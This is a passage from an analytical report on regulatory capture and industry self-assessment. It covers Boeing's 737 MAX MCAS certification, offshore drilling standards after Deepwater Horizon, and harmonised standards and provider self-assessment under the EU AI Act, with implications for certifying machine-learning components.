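Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who did so did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with its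 request to the FAA.

The higher limit made the pilots' reaction time much more important. Boeing assumed that they would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then, which Boeing thought pilots could handle. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had found the result "catastrophic". The redesigned MCAS could reach its limit in about nine seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of the simulator result. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

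The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, while the details stayed in Boeing's internal documents. Boeing had also revised many older 737 documents instead of writing new ones, so the description of MCAS was spread across several documents that went to separate groups of officials.

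Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013, employees discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. According to the minutes, emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, wrote to the inspector general that Boeing apparently meant to give European regulators the same description. Boeing replied to the committee that the participants had agreed to keep using the name MCAS.

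Some representatives saw the danger, but the FAA never heard about their concerns. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, one raised the effect of faulty sensor data and questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing concluded that repeated activation broke no real requirement and made only minor adjustments. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft after the crashes, the first two safety issues it listed were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands.

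Pressure from the company may have been one reason. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA had already required the two most senior people in the ODA unit to stop advocating for the company, as part of a 2015 settlement in which Boeing paid $12 million over a range of violations.

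On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Mistakes outside Boeing also contributed to the Lion Air crash. The day before, another crew had regained control of the same aircraft by cutting power to the stabiliser, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log.

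### Was the FAA captured?

In a report written by its Democratic staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss's test starts with the public interest, which is fairly clear here because the FAA is responsible for the safety of civil aviation. It is harder to determine why the agency approved an aircraft that crashed twice in five months.

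Ordinary engineering error explains much of the design. The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure to expect and how to respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting it and traced part of it to at least 1968. Boeing's engineers could have followed the guidance in good faith. But error does not explain why the simulator result and the representatives' concerns did not reach the FAA.

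Weak rules explain some of that. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models and the ODA structure did not make representatives independent enough. The House committee accepted that some of the representatives' omissions broke no rule.

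Industry had helped to shape this system, however. In 2012, Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems in certification. An FAA manager and an adviser from Boeing's ODA programme co-chaired the committee that made recommendations, and the FAA's response included expanding ODA, which gave manufacturers' employees more authority. Boeing's role is relevant to a charge of capture but does not prove it, because the FAA needed to hear from companies that used the system and Congress had asked for their involvement.

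Lack of staff is another strong explanation. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. There was about one engineer for every 62 authorised representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work. The FAA had very few specialists in how pilots interact with automation. An office this short of staff could miss the danger in MCAS without favouring Boeing. But the FAA had some control over the shortage. In February 2017, unions representing its engineers and inspectors warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%.

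Boeing's efforts to conceal MCAS are, if anything, evidence against capture. Its employees wanted to play the system down because they expected the FAA to demand more testing and training, and a company that controlled its regulator would have had less reason to hide it. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements, although a jury later acquitted one of them.

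The original approval of MCAS looks more like a failure of information than capture, made worse by a weak regulator and a company that withheld what it knew. The evidence for capture is stronger in other parts of the FAA's relationship with Boeing. FAA managers sided with the company against their own technical experts on the MAX's rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents from the certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of the wider safety organisation's staff responded, so unhappy employees may be over-represented. The most direct allegation came from staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which had a Republican chairman. They concluded that, after the crashes, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

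### Could the FAA do the work itself?

In March 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate subcommittee that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The FAA also argues that manufacturers' engineers know their products best, and it points to its safety record. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines had one passenger death while operating more than ten million flights a year. That record suggests extensive delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but it covers only American airlines, so it excludes the MAX crashes.

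Elwell's estimate also concerns the most extreme alternative, replacing all 1,500 representatives. Doubling the number of engineers in the Boeing office would cost a little over $4 million at the same average cost per employee, though the FAA might struggle to recruit people with the right experience. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took a similar middle position, holding that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is adequately involved. It believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

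### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses the main gaps in the MCAS case. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature. It must also approve each engineer a manufacturer selects for its ODA unit.

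The act also increased the penalties for putting pressure on representatives. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases involving allegations of such pressure. Boeing's gross profit approached $20 billion in 2018, so fines on this scale are unlikely to deter much. The reforms are also incomplete, since the Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of the 14 recommendations it made in 2021 as open, including one to update the rule for changed versions of existing aircraft.

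An expert panel created by the act reported on Boeing's safety culture in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. Boeing had reorganised the management of its ODA unit, and the panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate against representatives through decisions on pay and the order of lay-offs. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

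On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without refitting the bolts or recording the work.

This was a failure of manufacturing, not design approval, and it shows that taking authority back from a firm adds little if the regulator's inspectors see only what the factory has documented. Since 2019, FAA inspectors, rather than Boeing, had issued the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. They still did not catch that the bolts were missing, because the cabin wall hid the gap and no work record showed it.

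The FAA limited MAX production after the accident, but it did not end delegation. In May 2025, it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Boeing therefore entered 2026 with most of its authority over design findings intact, subject to the 2020 act, and with partial authority to release finished aircraft.

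### Approving machine-learning components

MCAS followed instructions that engineers had written, so anyone with its full description could have worked out what it would do with a false sensor reading. Machine-learning components are harder to check. If a company trains a neural network on labelled pictures to find the runway in camera images and help land an aircraft, its engineers cannot tell from the network's millions of parameters how it will handle a wet runway at dusk.

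The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. It proposes fitting AI into existing safety processes where possible and starting with lower-risk uses. A system that no longer changes is easier to approve because the version in the aircraft is the one the company tested.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out a more detailed method. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and in November 2025 it proposed formal specifications based on this work. In the central process, which EASA calls "learning assurance", the company defines the conditions in which the network will operate, such as light, weather and runway type. It then shows that its data represent those conditions, keeps the test data separate from the training data, and checks the trained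 network. Finally, it verifies that the version installed in the aircraft performs as the trained one did.

Testing alone would rarely prove that a critical component is reliable enough. If a network makes no errors in *n* independent test landings, the company can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in ten million with that confidence, the company would need about 30 million landings without an error. It would therefore probably also rely on other safeguards, such as a second sensor or a pilot who can take over. Boeing used similar reasoning when it assessed MCAS. It reduced the calculated risk to account for how rarely the aircraft would be in the relevant conditions, and it assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds.

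The FAA would probably keep the central findings on the first such network, because its policy is to retain new and critical items. EASA also allows approved companies to verify much of their own compliance, and decides how closely to involve itself partly by how new and critical an item is. As the technology became familiar, the company's authorised staff could take over several judgements:

- whether the training data cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly;
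- whether the test landings are truly independent, or merely different images from the same flights;
- how much credit to give a second sensor or an attentive pilot;
- whether a retrained network is a minor change or needs a new assessment.

The engineers who built the network are usually best placed to answer these questions, but their employer has the most to gain from a favorable answer. The 2020 act requires the FAA itself to check assumptions about pilots when the feature is critical, but the agency has no similarly specific duty to check the training data before it delegates.

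Retraining could be especially hard to oversee. Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on a military tanker, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the MAX version was different enough that Boeing should have highlighted it to the FAA as new. A retrained network may keep its name, structure and most of its paperwork, yet behave differently in conditions where the company did not intend to change its behaviour. If authorised representatives classify the change as minor, the FAA may have no reason to look at the network again.

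## When company practice becomes the public standard

Boeing's authorised representatives applied rules that the FAA had written. In other industries, firms also supply the content of the rules. A judge or inspector deciding what counts as "adequate" control of a risk will often look at what established companies already do. Over time, those companies' practices can become the standard by which officials judge the whole industry.

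### How a vague law acquires its content

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this process in her research on American employment law. She called it legal endogeneity because the law's meaning comes partly from inside the organisations it regulates.

The process starts with a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating but did not set out what they had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as written policies, grievance procedures and formal performance evaluations, which personnel managers and employment lawyers promoted as the way to satisfy the law. As more companies adopted these structures, they came to look like a normal part of a well-run firm. Judges, who had no clearer definition of compliance, began to treat them as evidence that an employer did not discriminate. An employer without a grievance procedure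 then had a legal reason to adopt one, whether or not the procedure reduced discrimination.

The Supreme Court took this last step in 1998, in two cases about harassment by supervisors, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*. It gave many employers a defence if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use their procedures. A practice that personnel departments had spent years promoting became part of the law. A written policy alone was not enough, however. Beth Ann Faragher won partly because the city she worked for had never distributed its policy to her and the other lifeguards.

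*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures, and eventually inferred from the mere presence of a structure that the employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power, and when the legal theory required them to rule on features of the organisation that nobody could observe. An inspector assessing an AI system that has not yet failed is in a similar position, because the inspector can see the company's risk committee and its minutes but cannot observe the chance of a rare failure.

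The sample is limited because it includes only disputes that ended in a judicial opinion, and many employers settle. Grievance procedures may also have improved between 1965 and 1999, which would have given judges some reason to trust them more. But a judge who relies on a procedure's existence never finds out whether it works, and Edelman and colleagues argue that this reliance weakens the law even where there is evidence of discrimination.

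Symbolic compliance means structures that look like compliance but have no demonstrated effect on the actual risk. The term does not imply fraud, and some of these structures may work well. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on the subject, treats the conditions under which they might be effective as a question for future research.

Legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec thinks financial regulation is open to the same process. In *Let's Talk* (2019), she identifies three of Edelman's conditions as especially relevant: the law is ambiguous, outcomes have no clear measures, and lawyers and other intermediaries stand between the law and the firm. Scholars have long known that banks influence a law by lobbying before it passes. Krawiec adds that banks can also influence it afterwards through how they interpret and implement it, until the authorities accept symbolic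 compliance as actual compliance.

Her earlier article, *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, covers more areas of American law, including environmental, securities and health care law. In each, an organisation can reduce or escape liability by showing that it has an "effective" internal compliance structure. Krawiec found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not.

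The condition about outcomes holds better in some parts of a bank than in others. German banks' estimates of default could be checked against the number of borrowers who defaulted. There is no comparable count to show whether a bank has followed the American guidance to subject its models to "effective challenge". A supervisor can see that a bank has a validation team that writes critical reports, but it is much harder to tell how many bad models the team has stopped.

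Legal endogeneity can operate without anyone trying to influence an official, and Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture. They would call it capture if an industry deliberately pressed a regulator to rely on its practices and drop stricter rules. Offshore drilling in the United States had elements of both.

### Industry standards in offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven men died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. The federal regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior.

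The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, wrote many of the rules that MMS enforced. Its technical experts drafted recommended practices and standards, which the Interior Department adopted as formal regulations. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling accepted that API had real expertise but concluded that its role as the industry's main lobbyist compromised it as a source of safety standards. One industry representative told the commission that API's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a standard that almost every operator could readily meet, rather than the industry's best practice.

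MMS had lawful and sensible reasons to use these texts. Since 1996, federal law has required agencies to use privately developed technical standards where practical, and API's engineers knew more about drilling than the agency did. According to the National Academies' summary, the commission also found that MMS had too few staff trained to enforce its regulations or make up for gaps in them.

The regulations barely covered some of the decisions that led to the blowout. They contained no meaningful requirements for cementing a well, testing the cement, or conducting the negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas flows in. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, yet its managers let the job go ahead, apparently without first confirming a good result. An MMS inspector who had learned of those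 tests would have had no specific rule to enforce.

API also opposed a compulsory Safety and Environmental Management System, under which MMS wanted each company to show that it had a complete system for managing its risks. Britain had adopted a similar requirement after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Operators there had to produce a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough for its stated use. *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, from Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, quotes the commission's finding that the industry was "an initial impediment" to reforms that MMS proposed in the early 1990s. API resisted the compulsory system through the following decade and argued for voluntary practices, although many companies in the Gulf already worked under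 such systems in the North Sea and Canada. It also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks.

The Interior Department announced the compulsory system in September 2010, five months after the blowout and almost two decades after Britain adopted its version. API had opposed the reform, but the core of the new rule was API's Recommended Practice 75, which the association had published in the 1990s as a voluntary programme.

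The National Commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American than in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. That makes it hard to attribute the difference to the nature of the work alone. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the safety case, because European regulators differed from MMS in other ways too. Deaths per hour are also a poor guide to the risk of a rare blowout.

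BP's record shows how a company can mistake one kind of safety for another. In 2009, it reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. During that decade, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as the prevention of falls, but neglected process safety, the control of major hazards. The reported fall in injuries may well have been real, but it was little evidence that BP had reduced the risk of a disaster.

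For the same reason, a compulsory management system might not have prevented the Macondo blowout. BP already claimed to have consistent management processes and rigorous risk management. Transocean had a safety manual, which some of its crews called hard to navigate. Weeks before the accident, 46% of the crew members surveyed on the Deepwater Horizon said some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. A regulator that checked only whether the companies had the required documents could have approved them all.

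The commission itself took some reassurance from the FAA's delegation of work to company engineers, an arrangement that later proved weaker than it looked. It presented civil aviation as an industry that had become much safer, and described the FAA's use of engineers employed by companies such as Boeing as "a good example" of sharing experts. The accident record gave it better grounds for reassurance than the arrangement alone, since major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991 while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. But Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011, a few months after the commission reported, and the earlier accident figures could not show how delegation would work on that aircraft.

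### Was the offshore regulator captured?

Most of the public criticism of MMS concerned its conflicts of interest rather than its standards. The agency both collected revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety. The National Commission, quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, wrote that "from birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". Reports by the department's inspector general had also described employees who accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry. According to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Regulatory Reforms*, the government replaced MMS on 1 October 2011 with three separate agencies for leasing, safety and revenue.

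Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, observes that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) looked like perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history, so most observers asked why the industry had captured the agency, and few asked how far it had done so or how much this had contributed to the spill. He presented his doubts at a seminar described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). The government had already separated revenue collection from safety regulation when it created MMS in 1982. The revenue unit was in Colorado, while the safety regulators worked mainly near the Gulf, especially in Louisiana. The worst misconduct occurred largely in the revenue unit, so it is weak evidence about the people who inspected rigs.

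Carrigan also doubts that the pursuit of revenue corrupted safety work. The two units had trouble passing production data to each other, which suggests to him that regulation, if anything, got in the way of collecting revenue. He puts more weight on outside pressure from Congress, presidents and a public that wanted more energy production. For years Congress watched MMS closely as a revenue collector but gave its safety work little critical attention, and the budget also favoured revenue. In *Reform in Real Time*, he describes how attention would return to energy costs and oil and gas taxes as concern about the spill faded.

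His wider data partly support the critics of MMS, since American agencies that combine regulation with other tasks perform worse on average. He suggests this may be because it is hard to balance conflicting goals against the need to coordinate related work. He argues in his later book that combining the tasks can still be better than separating them in some cases.

Carrigan's evidence strongly undercuts the idea that the double task explains the disaster. It bears much less on the charge about standards, because the location of MMS's offices does not explain why API's texts became federal rules. The record on the management system partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test. Regulators abroad already required such a system, MMS wanted to require one, and the trade association worked against the rule for years. The evidence of cause is incomplete, because politicians who wanted more drilling pushed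 in the same direction as API, and the commission's account does not separate their effect on the delay from API's.

The case is weaker on cement. The commission showed that the rules were inadequate, but not that the industry had asked MMS to leave cement out. An agency with too few experts could have missed the subject by relying on API to raise it. MMS's long effort to introduce the management system also counts against the view that its officials had simply adopted the industry's outlook. The evidence supports the conclusion that the industry deliberately influenced one important rule and that MMS depended more broadly on industry texts. Elected politicians had also given the agency little reason to be strict.

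Breaking up MMS did not address that dependence. When the new safety agency issued a rule on well control in 2016, it again incorporated an API standard, this time for blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency. The agency added requirements of its own, but a regulator still needs engineers who can tell where an industry standard is too weak, even when a separate agency collects the royalties.

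### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

MMS used standards that the industry had written for itself. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead relies on standards that the European Commission requests from private standards bodies, and many companies may assess their own systems against those standards.

The act imposes its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. Others have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The act largely leaves aircraft and cars to their own sectoral laws.

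Article 43 determines who assesses a high-risk system before it goes on the market. Any outside assessor is usually a "notified body", an auditor that a national authority has designated.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
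| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its existing law, often a notified body |

Suppose a company sells a model that controls the pressure in a city's gas network, where a failure could cause an explosion. The model is a safety component of critical infrastructure, so the company assesses it under the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. The company checks that its quality management system meets the act's requirements and examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the model complies. It then checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the model after sale match the documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, and no outside body has to examine the model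 first.

The requirements leave a lot to judgement. The model must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the risks that remain must be "acceptable". The act does not specify how many dangerous pressure readings the model may miss. Edelman's process begins with this kind of ambiguity.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asks the standards bodies to write them, assesses the result and publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that meets a published standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may show compliance another way, but they have to make the argument themselves. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, in a case about building materials, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it.

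American judges took decades to start treating company structures as evidence of compliance. The AI Act makes a comparable inference from the start, by presuming that a system complies if it follows a published standard. National authorities can still investigate a system after it is on sale, and under Article 82 they can act against one that complies with the act but presents a risk. For biometrics, however, following a published standard can also exempt the provider from outside assessment.

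### Who writes the AI standards

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, classed 55% of the committee's 143 members as representatives of companies or consultancies, while civil society had only a small share.

CEN and CENELEC describe their process as open and based on consensus. National standards bodies, not companies, hold the votes, and drafts go out for public comment. EU law also requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage consumer groups, trade unions, environmental groups and small firms to take part, and the EU helps to pay for this. These safeguards help prevent a single company from dictating the text, but they are less effective against an imbalance in the working groups, where large companies can afford to send specialists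 to meetings for years and a consumer group may have one person covering several committees.

A count of members cannot show capture, because it does not measure what the standards contain. Companies employ many of the people who know how to test an AI system, so a committee without them would probably write worse standards. There is also some evidence that JTC 21 has not simply adopted existing industry practice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre warned in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that international standards on AI risk management focused on risks to the organisation, whereas the act concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 has therefore been writing new European standards on topics such as risk management and quality management.

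A better test would compare the finished standards with the act's purposes. For the gas model, one standard might require the provider to "define and document" an acceptable rate of missed readings. Another might set a maximum rate, or at least require evidence from cold weather, when demand is highest. A provider with a dangerous model could meet the first standard by writing a good document. But a general standard has to cover gas networks, recruitment software and exam marking, so its drafters will struggle to set any numerical limit. The result may be vague even if no company tries to weaken it, and the provider would then decide what is acceptable, much as it would without a standard. Legislators who turn AI developers' own safety frameworks into legal duties face a similar problem.

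The European Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but they are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A draft on quality management became the first to reach public consultation at the end of October 2025.

The delay has also postponed the legal duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. If CEN and CENELEC meet their target, providers of Annex III systems will have about a year to apply the standards before the duties begin.

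In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. They had a reasonable argument, since a provider that must comply before the standards exist has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means. Neither this lobbying nor the committee's make-up shows that anyone deliberately slowed the standards.

The European Commission first proposed that the duties begin once standards and other support were available, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. Under that plan, a slow committee could have postponed the law, and companies with members on the committee would have gained time. The fixed dates remove that incentive to delay. The act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver or their work is inadequate. Like the experts in McCarty's model, this power could improve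 the standards without being used, provided the committee believes that the Commission has the engineers to carry out the threat.

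## When voluntary governance takes the place of law

For years, the American Petroleum Institute opposed a compulsory safety management system for offshore drilling and offered its own voluntary programme instead. Such voluntary measures can delay a law, weaken it or prevent it. The political economist Neil Malhotra gives the example of stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices plunge and may keep governments from imposing a tax (Stanford GSB, 2019).

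### When a voluntary measure pays

People who would benefit from a law usually have to organise, raise money and persuade legislators before they get it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) showed how firms can take advantage of this. If a firm voluntarily does enough of what people want, what the law would add may no longer be worth campaigning for. Economists had long studied how companies keep rivals out of a market by making entry unprofitable, and this is a political version of that strategy in which the firm deters its opponents by making them better off.

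For the firm, a voluntary measure is worthwhile if

v < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where v is the cost of the measure, L is the cost of the law to the firm, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances that the law passes without and with the measure.

Suppose a law on toxic emissions would cost an industry $100 million and prevent $120 million of harm to its neighbours. The neighbours can campaign for the law at a cost of $30 million, with a 50% chance of success. The campaign is worth $30 million to them on average (half of $120 million, minus $30 million), so they go ahead. The industry then faces an expected cost of $50 million.

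The industry then offers a voluntary programme that costs $20 million and prevents $70 million of harm. The law would now prevent only another $50 million of harm. A campaign with a 50% chance of success would bring the neighbours $25 million on average, less than the campaign costs, so they give up. They would also give up if the industry offered a cheaper programme that only looked as good.

| | Industry's expected cost | Neighbours' expected gain |
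|---|---|---|
| No programme, so the neighbours campaign | $50 million | $30 million |
| Programme that prevents $70 million of harm | $20 million | $70 million |
| Programme that appears to do so but prevents $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |

The genuine programme leaves both sides better off than a campaign would. It also compares well with the law, which would cost another $80 million to prevent another $50 million of harm. If the neighbours can judge the programme accurately, they can't lose by giving up on a campaign, because they would campaign if they expected to do better that way. But they may be unable to judge it, which would give the industry a reason to choose the cheaper version.

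Forestalling a law could count as capture if an industry persuades legislators to rely on a voluntary programme that it knows is weak. If the programme makes the law unnecessary, preventing the law has not harmed the public.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation increased. They used membership of conservation groups as an indirect measure of the threat, but places with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors or more demanding customers.

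In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) added boycotts and the passage of time to the theory. In their model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Who benefits depends on whether there is an active regulator. Without one, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts firms. Egorov and Harstad wrote in an earlier version that an active regulator reverses these results, so that firms benefit and activists lose. The firm then regulates itself to pre-empt public regulation, while activists use boycotts to make such regulation more likely.

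### Whether voluntary measures reduce support for law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used experiments with voters, activists and government officials to test whether voluntary programmes forestall regulation. The proposed regulations were strict, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. All three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter rules when they learned that companies had adopted relatively modest voluntary programmes.

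The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues had reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. One company's promise may therefore do little to reduce the demand for law. The finding is more relevant to joint commitments, such as the voluntary accord on AI controls that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

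In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) reached a different conclusion after two experiments whose hypotheses and methods they had registered in advance. The experiments involved more than 2,800 people, in samples designed to represent the American population. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Some were also told that the company supported or opposed a bill requiring refundable deposits on bottles. Both statements were true, since Coca-Cola had taken different sides in different places. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but did not make its position on the bill more persuasive.

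Kim and colleagues designed the second experiment to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose a less familiar issue, neonicotinoid insecticides, which harm bees, because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce use of these insecticides, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so that opposing it would seem acceptable. The possible rules were a full ban, a ban for lawns and gardens, and a labelling requirement.

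Support for regulation rose slightly. It was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read about Walmart's efforts than among those who had not, and about 5 points higher when Kim and colleagues compared the same people's answers before and after. The 3-point difference is about one seventh of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary variation in people's opinions. Two opposing effects may explain the small change. Participants who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, which tended to go with more support for regulation, but they also thought the problem was already being solved, which tended to go with less.

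Kim and colleagues repeated the industry-wide test from the earlier study and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant result. This group is better for testing whether the information can change minds at all, but the full sample is probably closer to real politics, where many people never notice what companies have promised.

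In two studies reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found that a company's announcement about practices such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs can increase support for laws making those practices compulsory, although the effect depends on people's political orientation. When a large company has already switched to cage-free eggs, people can see that the change is feasible, and a law would only require other companies to do the same. Malhotra and colleagues, by contrast, asked about rules that went much further than the voluntary programmes, so the companies' efforts could look like a reason to accept less than those rules would require.

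This difference, and the difference between one company and a whole industry, may explain much of the disagreement. Neither explains why Kim and colleagues failed to reproduce the industry-wide effect in their full sample. People may have become so used to corporate pledges that they learn little from another one, or the original effect may have been smaller than it appeared.

In a related experiment shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) found that the chance to invest in a climate-conscious fund did not weaken support for climate regulation among a representative sample of 2,051 people. The published version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), measures support by political donations and voting intentions, and reports similar results from the United Kingdom. If anything, support rose modestly. But these participants were deciding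 about their own savings, and people may react differently when they hear that an industry is acting for them.

None of the experiments shows how legislators act on a real bill. Malhotra and colleagues did survey officials, but a survey answer is weak evidence of how an official would vote on a law after months of meetings with an industry. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies reveal little about whether voluntary efforts make firms more credible when they lobby regulators directly. This gap is especially important in safety-critical industries, because few voters have an opinion on how to test the cement in an oil well or the training data for an aircraft's neural network. A small number of legislators and officials decide such matters, and many of them hear from the firms regularly.

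Advocacy for legislation can also decline without any change in public opinion. Dana and Nadler describe how activists have moved substantial resources from public politics to campaigns against individual companies, partly because U.S. federal legislation is so slow. A group that spends its budget on winning a company's pledge has less to spend on campaigning for a bill.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

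The experiments do not show whether voluntary measures reduce the harm. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers better evidence, because American factories have to report their toxic emissions whether or not they participate in it.

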